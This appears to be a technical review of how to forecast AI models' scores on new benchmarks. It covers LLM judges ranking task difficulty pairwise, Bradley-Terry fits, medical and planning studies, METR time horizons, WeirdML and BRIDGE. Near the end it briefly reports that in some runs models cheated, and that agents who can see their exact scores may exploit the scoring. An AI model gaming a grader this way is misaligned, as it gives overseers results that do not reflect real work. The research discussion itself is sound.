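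Difficulty estimates are unreliable for tasks that no agent has solved, even when the tests are sound. The results show only that such a task is too hard for the agents that tried it. If the same agents attempted two unsolved tasks, the Rasch model gives both the same difficulty, and that value depends mostly on the assumptions built into the fit. The judge then learns from identical labels for the two tasks, even though the next generation of models may be able to solve one while the other stays unsolved for a decade.

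## Asking models which of two problems is harder

A judge can read two tasks and pick the harder one, even if no agent has solved either. It doesn't need to learn from fitted difficulties or give either task a numerical score.

Models may find it easier to compare two problems than to rate one, because a rating depends on the scale as well as the task. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched the existing ones on 37.75% of the problems, compared with 33% for random guessing. A small conventional model trained on labelled problems reached 86%. GPT-4o may have had a fair idea of which problems were harder without knowing where LeetCode divides medium from hard, which it wouldn't need to know to compare two problems.

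### From verdicts to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns a pile of verdicts into one scale. It gives each problem a score β such that

P(the judge picks i as harder than j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ)

This is the Rasch formula with a second problem in place of the target. The fitted scores are the ones that make the actual verdicts most probable.

Suppose four judges compare problems A, B and C, seeing each pair in both orders, which gives eight verdicts per pair. They judge B harder than A, C harder than B, and C harder than A six times each. They later compare a fourth problem, D, only with C, and split four to four.

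| Problem | Comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | −0.76 |
| B | 50% | 0 |
| C | 67% | 0.76 |
| D | 50% | 0.76 |

As in the Rasch model, only differences between scores matter, and the table sets B's score to zero. D won half its comparisons, just as B did, but its only opponent was C, so the model gives D the same score as C. The scores can also be used to predict comparisons that nobody made, such as an 82% chance that a judge would pick D over A.

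The verdicts on A and B alone imply a gap of 1.10, as do the verdicts on B and C alone. With both gaps that large, C would beat A 90% of the time, but the judges picked C only 75% of the time, so the fitted gaps are smaller. If the judges had picked C over every other problem every time, no finite score for C would have been high enough, so researchers often add a small penalty on large scores.

A judge may also favour a problem because of its position in the prompt. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that this bias makes it risky to fit a Bradley-Terry model to raw verdicts. A simple remedy is to show each pair twice, in opposite orders.

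### Medical examination questions

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) compares models' difficulty ratings with their verdicts on which of two questions is harder. The study used 667 retired questions from the USMLE, the American licensing exam for doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the American licensing exam for physician assistants. Each question's difficulty was known from real examinees' answers.

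Six open-weight models served as judges. To rate a question, a judge read it with its correct answer and placed it on a percentile scale from 0 to 100. To compare two questions, it picked the one it predicted fewer examinees would answer correctly. The judge compared each question with about 40 others, seeing each pair in both orders. A question picked both times got a win. If the pick changed with the order, each question got half a win. The table gives rank correlations with the real difficulties, and the share of pairs for which the pick was the same in both orders.

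| Judge | USMLE, rating | USMLE, pairs | PANCE, rating | PANCE, pairs | Same verdict in both orders (USMLE, PANCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.439 | 83%, 86% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.263 | 0.396 | 0.249 | 0.348 | 75%, 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.226 | 0.318 | 80%, 81% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.239 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.246 | 71%, 69% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.134 | 0.232 | 0.131 | 0.158 | 78%, 76% |
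| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.062 | 81%, 82% |

Pairwise comparisons did better than ratings in 11 of the 12 cases. Xiong and colleagues report that Raina and Gales found a larger gap in 2024 with ChatGPT-3.5 on reading-comprehension questions, where comparisons reached a correlation of 0.404 and ratings reached 0.183.

The comparisons took about 40 model calls per question and the ratings took one, but the extra calls explain only part of the comparisons' lead. With five comparisons per question, or about five calls, pairwise judgement still did better than ratings for all six judges on the USMLE and for three of the six on the PANCE. The prompts also gave the judge different roles. The rating prompt told it to act as an experienced question writer, while the comparison prompt told it to act as an examinee and asked where examinees would go wrong. Nobody has tested how much of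 the lead comes from that wording.

Most judges reached about 95% of their final correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per question. More comparisons average out a judge's random errors but not a consistent misjudgment of what examinees find hard. Gemma 3's correlation on the PANCE was 0.06 after both five and 40 comparisons. When the order of a pair was swapped, it chose the same question 82% of the time, but it was right on 53% of pairs. Gemma 4 was right on about 64%, rising above 80% for the pairs furthest apart in difficulty.

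Using a stronger model as the judge helped at least as much as switching from ratings to pairwise comparisons. On held-out questions, a single rating from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached correlations of 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on the PANCE. Gemma 4's pairwise scores, combined with simple features such as question length, reached 0.425 and 0.450. Xiong and colleagues collected ratings but no comparisons from Claude Opus 5 for this test, so it is unclear whether comparisons would help a judge that strong.

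### Giving the judge a rubric

*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), by the same three researchers, tests whether written guidance improves the verdicts. Claude Opus 5 read the training questions with their real difficulties and wrote two rubrics for each examination, one for rating and one for comparing.

The rubrics seem sensible. In one PANCE question, a woman wants a copper contraceptive coil, and the examinee must pick the item in her medical history that rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The case needs little reasoning, but few examinees learn this fact, and the wrong options include more familiar warning signs. Under the PANCE rubric for comparisons, the judge should not treat such questions as easy merely because the fact seems elementary to a language model.

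Even so, the rubrics did not reliably help. Twelve judges rated held-out questions with and without them. With rubrics, the correlation fell for all five commercial judges on both examinations, though Claude Opus 5's fell only slightly, from 0.443 to 0.436 on one and from 0.488 to 0.476 on the other. For the seven open-weight judges, it rose in 6 of 14 cases, counting each judge on each examination as one case. Those seven also compared 1,200 pairs of questions per examination, seeing each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, they were right 52% to 64% of the time. Adding one raised accuracy by at most about two percentage points in 8 of the 14 cases and lowered it by up to five points in the others. In 11 of the 14, verdicts also depended more on the order of the questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when criteria point to different questions, the order may decide which criterion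 the judge weighs most.

The rubrics did change how the judges used the scale. The prompt told the judges that questions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, so ratings should have averaged around 50. Without a rubric, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 on the USMLE and 12 on the PANCE, and never went above 68. Claude Opus 5 averaged 25 and 20. Both ranked the questions better than most of the other judges did, but rated nearly all of them too low. With the rubric, Claude Opus 5's averages rose to 39 and 26. A pairwise judge avoids this kind of error because it only picks the harder of two questions, but its verdicts therefore can't be used to tell how hard the questions are overall.

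### Planning problems

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested both formats on planning problems and found ratings far more accurate than comparisons. In these problems, the solver has to find a series of actions that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order or delivering parcels between cities. Difficulty was defined as the length of the shortest plan, which a search program had computed. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B, first saw 20 problems of other kinds with their plan lengths. It then either rated a new problem from 0 to 100 or said which of two needed the longer plan.

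| Method | Blocks | Parcels | Blocks with meaningless names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| Pairwise verdicts | 0.640 | 0.444 | 0.489 | 0.524 |
| Counting the unmet goals | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |

Debnath and colleagues caution that they had only about 2.5 comparisons per problem, from 150 random pairs among 120 problems, and they expect that more would help. They also scored each problem by how often it was judged the harder of the pair, regardless of how hard the other problem was. With so few comparisons, even a judge that made no mistakes would, by a rough calculation, reach a correlation of only about 0.7, because a middling problem compared only with two harder ones scores as low as the easiest. The average correlation of 0.524 is therefore weak evidence that the judge compares problems badly.

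Qwen's ratings also drew on twenty examples with known plan lengths, which indicated the scale, whereas the medical judges had no example questions when they rated without a rubric. The two experiments suggest that comparison helps most when the judge lacks information about the scale, and that a few labelled examples may address the same problem with less computation. A fair test would give both formats the same examples and the same number of calls.

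### Difficult for whom?

The medical judges were predicting what people find hard. To predict a particular model's score, a forecaster needs to know the difficulty for that model instead. Difficulty for a typical model is a third measure, in between the two.

Human difficulty is the easiest of these to find, because many datasets include labels for it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that such labels mainly reflect what is hard for people rather than for current models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures difficulty for a typical model as the share of a reference group of models that get the problem wrong, and stresses that this share depends on which models are in the group. Some collections mix the two kinds of label. In Easy2Hard-Bench, a set of problems with standardised difficulty labels, three of the six parts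 take their labels from people's results and three from models' results (*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, 2025).

Human judgements of difficulty can agree well with how hard problems are for a typical model. *RankLLM* (2026) computed difficulties from 30 models' answers to 35,550 questions and reports 90% agreement with human judgements. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) found that difficulties estimated from many models' results matched the majority view of people who ranked the problems. But pooling results averages out each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, which matter when forecasting how a single model will do.

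Xiong and colleagues had 13 models answer the questions in the medical data. A question's difficulty for examinees was only weakly correlated with whether a given model got it wrong (0.08 to 0.27). Gemma 4 was the best open-weight model at judging what examinees find hard, but its own mistakes had the lowest correlation with human difficulty on the USMLE. Strong models make few mistakes, which limits how high this correlation can go, but the limit is above 0.08. Anyone who used Gemma 4's ranking to predict Gemma 4's own mistakes would probably do badly.

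The planning study shows the same gap in a better-controlled test. Debnath and colleagues took 40 block-stacking problems and replaced the names of actions and relations with meaningless ones. Every problem kept the same shortest plan, so by their measure it was just as hard, but Qwen 2.5-72B's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Renaming also affects some models more than others. In another test, Google's Gemma2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B each solved 40% of ordinary block problems. On a separate set with meaningless names, Gemma2-9B solved 27.5% and Qwen2.5-14B solved none, so a single difficulty rating per problem cannot describe both models.

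*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) raises a related concern, that a judge other than the target may misjudge how hard a problem is for the target. A forecaster can at least specify in the prompt whose difficulty the judge should estimate. "Which of these will fewer examinees get right?" and "Which of these will GPT-4o more often get wrong?" may have different answers, and a prompt that asks only which problem is harder leaves the judge to decide which question to answer.

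### Problems the judge cannot solve

*Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) presents a pairwise method designed for problems that neither people nor models can solve yet. No one has results or answers for such problems, so a judge's comparisons may be the only evidence of their difficulty. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared problems from three sets: 34 mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination, 787 reading questions and 1,876 olympiad-level algebra problems. The models were instructed not to solve the problems. The algebra set has 1.76 million possible pairs, but 36 comparisons per problem were enough for stable scores.

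On the algebra problems, the scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with the human difficulty labels. That is much higher than in medicine, but the algebra set runs from easy contest questions to the hardest olympiad problems. The labels also come largely from expert ratings of the competitions, with GPT-4o filling the gaps, so a judge could do well by recognising which competition a problem came from. The scores hardly changed when the researchers reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, so the method tolerates occasional random errors. This test didn't cover a judge that makes the same mistake about a whole class of problems, as it might with problems beyond its ability.

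Ballon and colleagues argue that the method suits unsolvable problems because it needs no answers. Their experiments hardly test this, because the judges solved 83.5% and 86.5% of the algebra problems and current models are close to perfect on the other two sets. A more direct test would be whether o3 can correctly order the 300 or so algebra problems it got wrong. There is some reason to doubt that it can. In a sample of 50 of the easiest problems and 50 of the hardest, the judges separated the two groups well, but the problems a judge had failed were not always the ones it ranked hardest.

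The planning study contains better evidence that a judge can rank problems it cannot solve, although Debnath and colleagues do not present it that way. Qwen 2.5-72B solved none of the 40 parcel-delivery problems it attempted, yet its ratings of such problems had a correlation of 0.909 with the length of the shortest plan. This did not require much insight, because counting the undelivered parcels gives a correlation of 0.969. An unsolved problem in mathematics has no such count, and a short statement may need a very long proof.

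The medical judges could rely on the answer key, and the judges in Ge and colleagues' experiment could read the reference solution to a coding task. Neither experiment therefore shows how well a judge can assess the difficulty of an open problem.

Using an older model as the judge would allow a stronger test. A researcher could ask a model from 2024 to compare the difficulty of tasks that it and every other model of the time failed, then check whether later models solved the tasks in roughly the order it gave. The later results could not have been in the judge's training data.

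### Turning an order into a prediction

Even perfect judgments of which problem is harder cannot give a model's success rate. Bradley-Terry scores only measure difficulty relative to other problems, so the same judgments are compatible with a target model that solves every problem or none. To estimate success rates, a forecaster also needs anchors, which are tasks where the target's success rate is already known.

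One anchor is not enough, because the unit is also unknown. A gap on the Rasch scale describes a target's odds of success, while a gap on the Bradley-Terry scale describes the odds that the judge picks one problem over another, which depend on how consistent the judge is. The size of a gap also depends on the procedure, and Ballon and colleagues note that the spread of scores changes with the number of comparisons. On the full algebra set, o3's scores lay roughly between −1 and 1, but in the sample of 100 of its problems, the easy and hard groups were 6.12 apart on average.

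In the example with four problems, suppose the target solves problem A 90% of the time and problem C 50% of the time, which are log-odds of 2.20 and 0. B's score is halfway between theirs, so its predicted log-odds are 1.10, a success rate of 75%. If the target instead solved A 60% of the time and C 20%, the prediction for B would be 38% with the same verdicts. The prediction for D, which scored the same as C, would drop from 50% to 20%. Good anchors are tasks that the target sometimes fails, because if it always solves a task, we can't tell how far the task is below the target's limit.

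Xiong and colleagues in effect did this for examinees. They used 370 PANCE questions of known difficulty to convert Gemma 4's pairwise scores, along with the simple features, into difficulties for the other 158. Such anchor questions set the level and unit of the predictions but can't correct a poor ranking. The root-mean-square error was 1.02 logits, enough to turn a true 50% chance of a correct answer into a predicted 27% or 73%. On the USMLE, the error was 0.283 on that exam's own scale, compared with 0.311 for always predicting the average difficulty.

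Known results from a model can show how often it succeeds, which a ranking of problems by difficulty cannot. Debnath and colleagues built a router that sends each planning problem either to Qwen 2.5-72B or to a conventional planner that always succeeds. When the best version used only difficulty scores, 50% of the parcel problems were solved. That rose to 99% after they set the router's threshold with 140 known results from Qwen. The scores had not improved, but the results showed that Qwen fails on almost all parcel problems, so the router could stop sending those problems to Qwen.

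For a draft benchmark, the easiest anchors to get are tasks from existing benchmarks that the target has already attempted. The judge then has to compare one team's tasks with another's, which is harder than comparing two versions of the same dataset, as in Park and colleagues' matched pairs. A team that doubts the judge's comparisons across benchmarks can instead run the target on a few of its own draft tasks, chosen from the top, middle and bottom of the judge's ranking.

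## Judging how long tasks take people, and what else makes them hard for AI

Anchor tasks tie a judge's ranking to one target's results. The time a skilled person takes on each task can serve as a difficulty scale for every target, because it doesn't depend on any model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses this scale to measure time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they solve.

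### Fitting a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97, mostly software tasks, take one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning projects with a fixed length of eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half.

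Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(k(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with k log h as the ability and k log t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from how long people take, rather than being estimated from models' results as in the Rasch model, so a task has a place on the scale before any model has attempted it.

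Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, k is 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and an agent with a one-hour horizon has these chances:

| Task length | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

A team could use such a curve to predict an agent's score on a draft benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has three tasks that the team expects to take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. The agent's chances of success are 77%, 50% and 23%, so the predicted score is 50%. If people really need only a third of those times, the chances are 89%, 72% and 44%, and the agent will score 68%. On this curve, a threefold error in the times shifts each prediction by 0.95 logits.

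Length predicts success well across the whole set, with the logarithm of human time accounting for 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. Some of that comes from the wide range of lengths, since almost any model does better on three-second tasks than on eight-hour ones. When a rough reanalysis posted online left out the single-step tasks, the figure fell to about 50%.

### Why long tasks are hard to time

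Human times are noisy even for short tasks. METR (2026) notes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer. Who does the task matters far more. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

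Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In the 2025 study, about half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558). At that rate, getting three successful times for a 40-hour task would take six attempts and up to 240 hours of paid work, nearly a tenth of the 2,529 hours that METR used for the whole set. The task lengths are based only on successful attempts, which biases them downwards, because someone who gives up after eight hours would probably have needed longer to finish. Professionals are also reluctant to do long programming jobs without AI help. For MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks, researchers could not get any human times.

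METR fills such gaps with estimates, more often for its longest tasks than for its short ones. It used estimates for 21 tasks in the 2025 study. In an online discussion of METR's data, Alexander Barry recalled hearing that only about 60% of such estimates came within a factor of three of the measured times, though he was unsure of the details. If that figure is right and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is a factor of 3.7, or 1.1 logits on the curve above.

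Random errors in the task times make strong models' horizons too long. A task listed at 16 hours is more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, so such tasks are shorter on average than listed, and a model that solves half of them gets an inflated horizon. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no cut to 60%. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

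### WeirdML: horizons from judges' estimates

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one, the solver has to write a program that trains on 1,000 labelled examples and then recognises which of five shapes is hidden among 512 points. The benchmark's author could not afford to pay people to do the tasks, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses judges' estimates of how long they would take instead of measured times.

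The four judges were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. For each task, they estimated how long a median AI researcher, working alone and without AI help, would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. The prompt described the researcher's tools, the graphics card, and a limit of five official submissions. For each ten-point score band, it also included one program that a language model had written for the task, if one existed, along with its score.

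Each target had about five runs per task, and a run counted as a pass if it reached a given score and a failure if it didn't. The author paired every pass or failure with all four judges' estimates, which gives up to 2,000 data points per target, and fitted a curve of the same shape as METR's. The same run appears many times, so these points are far from independent, and the author therefore measured uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. The table shows four of the ten successive record-holders.

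| Target | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes | 4 to 51 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours | 1.0 to 3.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours | 8.6 to 24.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours | 21.6 to 62.4 hours |

The horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and in METR's more recent data it is around four months.

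Nobody has timed a person on these tasks, so the judges' estimates have not been properly checked. The author guessed the times for three tasks before looking at the judges' estimates, and the guesses were lower by a factor of three for a score of 25% and a factor of eight for 95%. The judges also disagreed with one another, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually gave the shortest times. GPT-5's horizon on METR's own tasks is about 2 hours 17 minutes, less than a sixth of its WeirdML horizon. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for this to count as a test, but like the author's guesses, it suggests that the judges' estimates may be too long.

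The author is fairly confident that the judges overestimated the times for the highest scores. A person with several weeks could simulate extra data, work out how the original data were made, or label examples by hand, and the judges may not have accounted for these tricks. The author trusts the trend much more than the individual horizons.

That is reasonable if the judges overestimate all task times by the same factor, because then every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The author's guesses suggest that the error grows with task length, which would make the doubling time look too short. Suppose the true horizon grows from one hour to four hours in a year, a doubling every six months. If the judges multiply short times by three and long ones by six, the horizon appears to grow from three hours to 24, a doubling every four months. When the author adjusted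 the judges' times to match the three sets of guesses, the doubling time rose from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

Random errors also exaggerate the growth. According to METR's analysis, they make strong models' horizons too long, and by the same logic they make weak models' horizons too short. If random error accounted for a fifth of the variation in the judges' times (on a logarithmic scale), four real doublings would look like roughly five. Because both kinds of error exaggerate the growth, the true doubling time is probably somewhat longer than 4.8 months.

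The prompt may also bias the time estimates, because it shows the judges programs and their scores. A judge that sees no program above 90% may reasonably infer that 95% is very hard and estimate that it would take a long time. The estimates would then partly reflect how well models had done, and a curve relating models' success to those times would fit better than it should. Asking the same judges again without showing them the programs would show how much this matters.

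The author also checked whether the method gave consistent results for GPT-5. If human time measures difficulty correctly, GPT-5 should have about the same horizon whether the pass mark is low or high, but its horizon was shorter at high pass marks. The adjustment based on the author's guesses widened this gap because it shortened the human times most at the high pass marks. The guesses may be too low, or human time may not reflect difficulty in the same way at low and high pass marks. The author slightly favours the second explanation and would not be surprised to find the same effect with real times. For example, a person might spend as long on a task that needs a clever idea and little code as on one that needs a lot of routine code and no ideas, but the second would be much easier for a language model.

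### Judges' estimates against human times

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the WeirdML judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks that had human completion times. The judges read each task's description and example times for tasks of different difficulty, then estimated how many minutes an expert would need.

On SWE-bench Verified, people labelled each task with an estimate of how long a fix would take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The judges' estimates covered too narrow a range and poorly separated the longer groups. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles from competitions, the human time is how long it took until somebody first solved the puzzle. The judges got the order of these tasks broadly right but consistently overestimated the times. The comparison may be partly unfair, because the first person to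 solve a competition puzzle is usually faster than an ordinary expert.

The judges gave times that were too long on Cybench, and also on WeirdML if its author's guesses are right. The errors in spacing differed between benchmarks. The SWE-bench estimates were too close together, which makes a growing horizon appear to grow more slowly than it does, while the WeirdML estimates seem to be too far apart. A correction worked out on one benchmark may therefore make another's estimates worse. A team that wants to use a judge's times would do better to time people on a few of its own tasks, including short and long ones, and use the results to correct both the overall level of the estimates and their spacing.

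Language models also misjudge how long tasks will take them. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated their own times by a factor of four to seven across 68 tasks, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents' forecasts of their own running times were also mostly too high on longer tasks. Neither result tests estimates of human time. Models might do better at those, because their training text describes how long people take. Garikaparthi's models also often misordered pairs of tasks whose complexity labels were misleading, and GPT-5 got only 18% of one set of deliberately counter-intuitive pairs right. This is more worrying for a forecaster, because a judge that relies on such labels could make the same mistake about people.

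### BRIDGE: human time from models' results

The main purpose of BRIDGE is to work in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues start with models' successes and failures, fit a difficulty for each task, and convert the difficulty into the time a person would need. They use an extension of the Rasch model:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

As before, θ is the target's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The new number, a, is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger targets from weaker ones. A target whose ability is one unit below a task's difficulty succeeds 27% of the time when a is 1 and 5% when a is 3.

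The fit combined METR's tasks with SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (office and professional work). About half of the possible model-task pairs had a result. That was enough for stable difficulty estimates, which kept a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals when half of the results were removed at random.

Liu and colleagues expected difficulty to rise with the logarithm of human time, and they argue for this from two trends. If ability, measured in log-odds, rises by a steady amount each year, and METR's horizon multiplies by a steady factor each year, then ability rises in step with the logarithm of the horizon. A target has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and the length of such a task is its horizon. Difficulty should therefore be a straight-line function of log time:

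log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

On METR's tasks, where people's times were available, a straight line relating difficulty to log time accounted for 81% of the variation in log time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 took ten minutes, a task of difficulty 2 would take 51 minutes and one of difficulty 4 about four hours and 20 minutes.

The 81% is impressive, but the task lengths here also range from seconds to 30 hours. If their standard deviation is about a factor of 20, a rough guess from the mix of tasks, the line's estimate for a typical task is still off by a factor of three or four. The line sorts tasks into minutes, hours or days more reliably than it separates a one-hour task from a three-hour one.

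On the other benchmarks, BRIDGE did better than the judges. Its estimated times for SWE-bench Verified rose from each labelled group to the next. On Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and double the recorded times, although they accounted for only 45% of the variation. BRIDGE also did better than a simpler method that used the share of models that had solved each task, without allowing for how strong those models were. That method's estimates were much too short.

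Liu and colleagues then converted the ability of the best model in each two-month period into a time horizon. The horizon doubled about every six months and had reached roughly two hours by late 2025. This result is only partly independent of METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues regard it as independent support. They used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into time, so an error in the slope of that conversion would change the doubling time in proportion. The result does show that models' abilities rose at a similar pace when they added many other tasks and agents to the data.

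A team with an untested benchmark cannot use BRIDGE by itself, because the method needs models' results on the new tasks. It also does not help with the tasks that are hardest to time. Liu and colleagues left out Cybench tasks that no model had solved, since their difficulties would be unreliable, and a project that takes people three months is likely to be a task that no model has solved. A judge could instead predict b from a task's text, as in the methods of Truong and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues, and the line would then convert b into hours. Liu and colleagues mention that the two kinds of method can work together but do not test the combination, which would have the errors of both the judge and the line.

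Liu and colleagues' results also show that human time leaves out much of what makes tasks hard for models. On METR's tasks, the discrimination, which measures how steeply success falls as difficulty rises, is 3.92. At that value, a target model's success falls from 80% to 50% when difficulty rises by 0.35 units, which corresponds to a task about a third longer. When Kwa and colleagues plotted success against human time, the same fall required tasks four to six times longer. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues reduced repeated runs to a single pass or fail, which makes the curves steeper. Most of the rest presumably comes from tasks that are much harder or easier for models than expected from their length.

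### Tasks of the same length

METR found such differences with GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR plans six runs per task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each run, it would succeed in all six on only one task in 64.

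These differences also affect the horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's fit describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. If a typical task of a given length has an 80% chance of success, an unusually easy one can raise that by at most 20 points, but an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80, so the average over all tasks of that length is below 80%. Barry points out that some of this apparent variation in difficulty comes from errors in the human times. For example, a 30-minute task wrongly listed at two hours will look surprisingly easy.

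In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to look for properties that explain these differences. Many people who work with agents believe agents do best on software tasks where progress is easy to check and no new ideas are needed. The researcher had GPT-5.4 act as a judge and examine METR's longer tasks for such properties. The judge worked inside each task's environment with the tools an agent would have, but its job was not to solve the task. It then scored each task on about 25 factors, most of them yes or no, including whether an agent could check its exact score, whether known methods were enough, whether the work was similar to what models train on, and whether a mistake could be undone.

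The researcher compared the factors with each task's residual, the part of a target's result that the task's length does not explain. Suppose a target's time-horizon curve predicts a 60% success rate on a task, and the target succeeds in 25% of its runs. The analysis subtracts the observed rate from the predicted one, which gives a residual of 35 points. Higher residuals mean the task is harder for the target than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the residuals over four targets, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

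Before the main analysis, the researcher picked the three factors that seemed most promising. One was whether a task either let an agent raise its score step by step with known methods or was too routine to require this. All three factors had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. Among the wider set, only one factor, whether an agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew, was statistically significant in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of three measures. Without the correction for testing many factors at once, few others would have been significant, and some of those would have had effects in the wrong direction.

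The judge also rated directly, from −10 to 10, how much harder each task was for AI than for people. This is the most interesting item in the prompt for a forecaster because it is a direct estimate of the residual, but the researcher's discussion does not mention how well it did. The three measures of success were defined for yes-or-no factors, and this rating was one of three that used a wider scale. Correlating this rating with the residuals would need no new runs and would test whether it contains information that the separate factors miss.

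### Weighing the null result

The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons why the analysis might have missed this difference.

- **A narrow set of tasks.** Almost all of METR's tasks are software, machine-learning or cybersecurity work that a program can grade. If nine tasks in ten are easy to check, the comparison depends on the remaining tenth.
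- **Crude factors.** A yes-or-no answer treats a task that needs one small new idea like a task that needs a research breakthrough. Some definitions were vague, and the researcher checked only a limited number of the judge's answers.
- **Noisy data.** Human times contain large errors, and runs in which a model cheated count as failures even if the model could have solved the task honestly.
- **A complicated pattern.** Several properties may matter together, in ways that no single factor can capture.

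Errors in the listed task times could easily hide a real effect. If a task is listed at three hours but takes one, a target model with a three-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 50% but, on the curve used earlier, a true rate of 72%. That 22-point residual comes entirely from the timing error. With about a hundred tasks and 25 factors, a correlation would also have to reach roughly 0.3 to remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, so a factor could matter a fair amount and still go undetected.

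The choice of targets makes the problem worse. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the same curve predicts 94% success on a 30-minute task. The model can beat that prediction by at most six percentage points. For strong targets, short tasks can therefore rarely show which properties make work easier than expected, though they can still show which make it harder.

Cheating may also have offset part of the benefit of visible scores. An agent that can see its exact score can use it to improve its work, but it may also find it easier to exploit the scoring. Runs with detected cheating were counted as failures, so the two effects could cancel out and make tasks with visible scores look no easier than the rest. Leaving those runs out would test this.

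Two earlier findings suggest that factors other than length also matter, despite the null result. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. They added the 16 scores together, which averages out some of the error in each, while the later analysis mostly tested factors separately. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the judges' ratings predicted which coding tasks agents would solve. Their test was easier in one respect, because a rating could help just by showing that a task was long. Their judge also used five-point scales and read the reference solution, which GPT-5.4 could not see.

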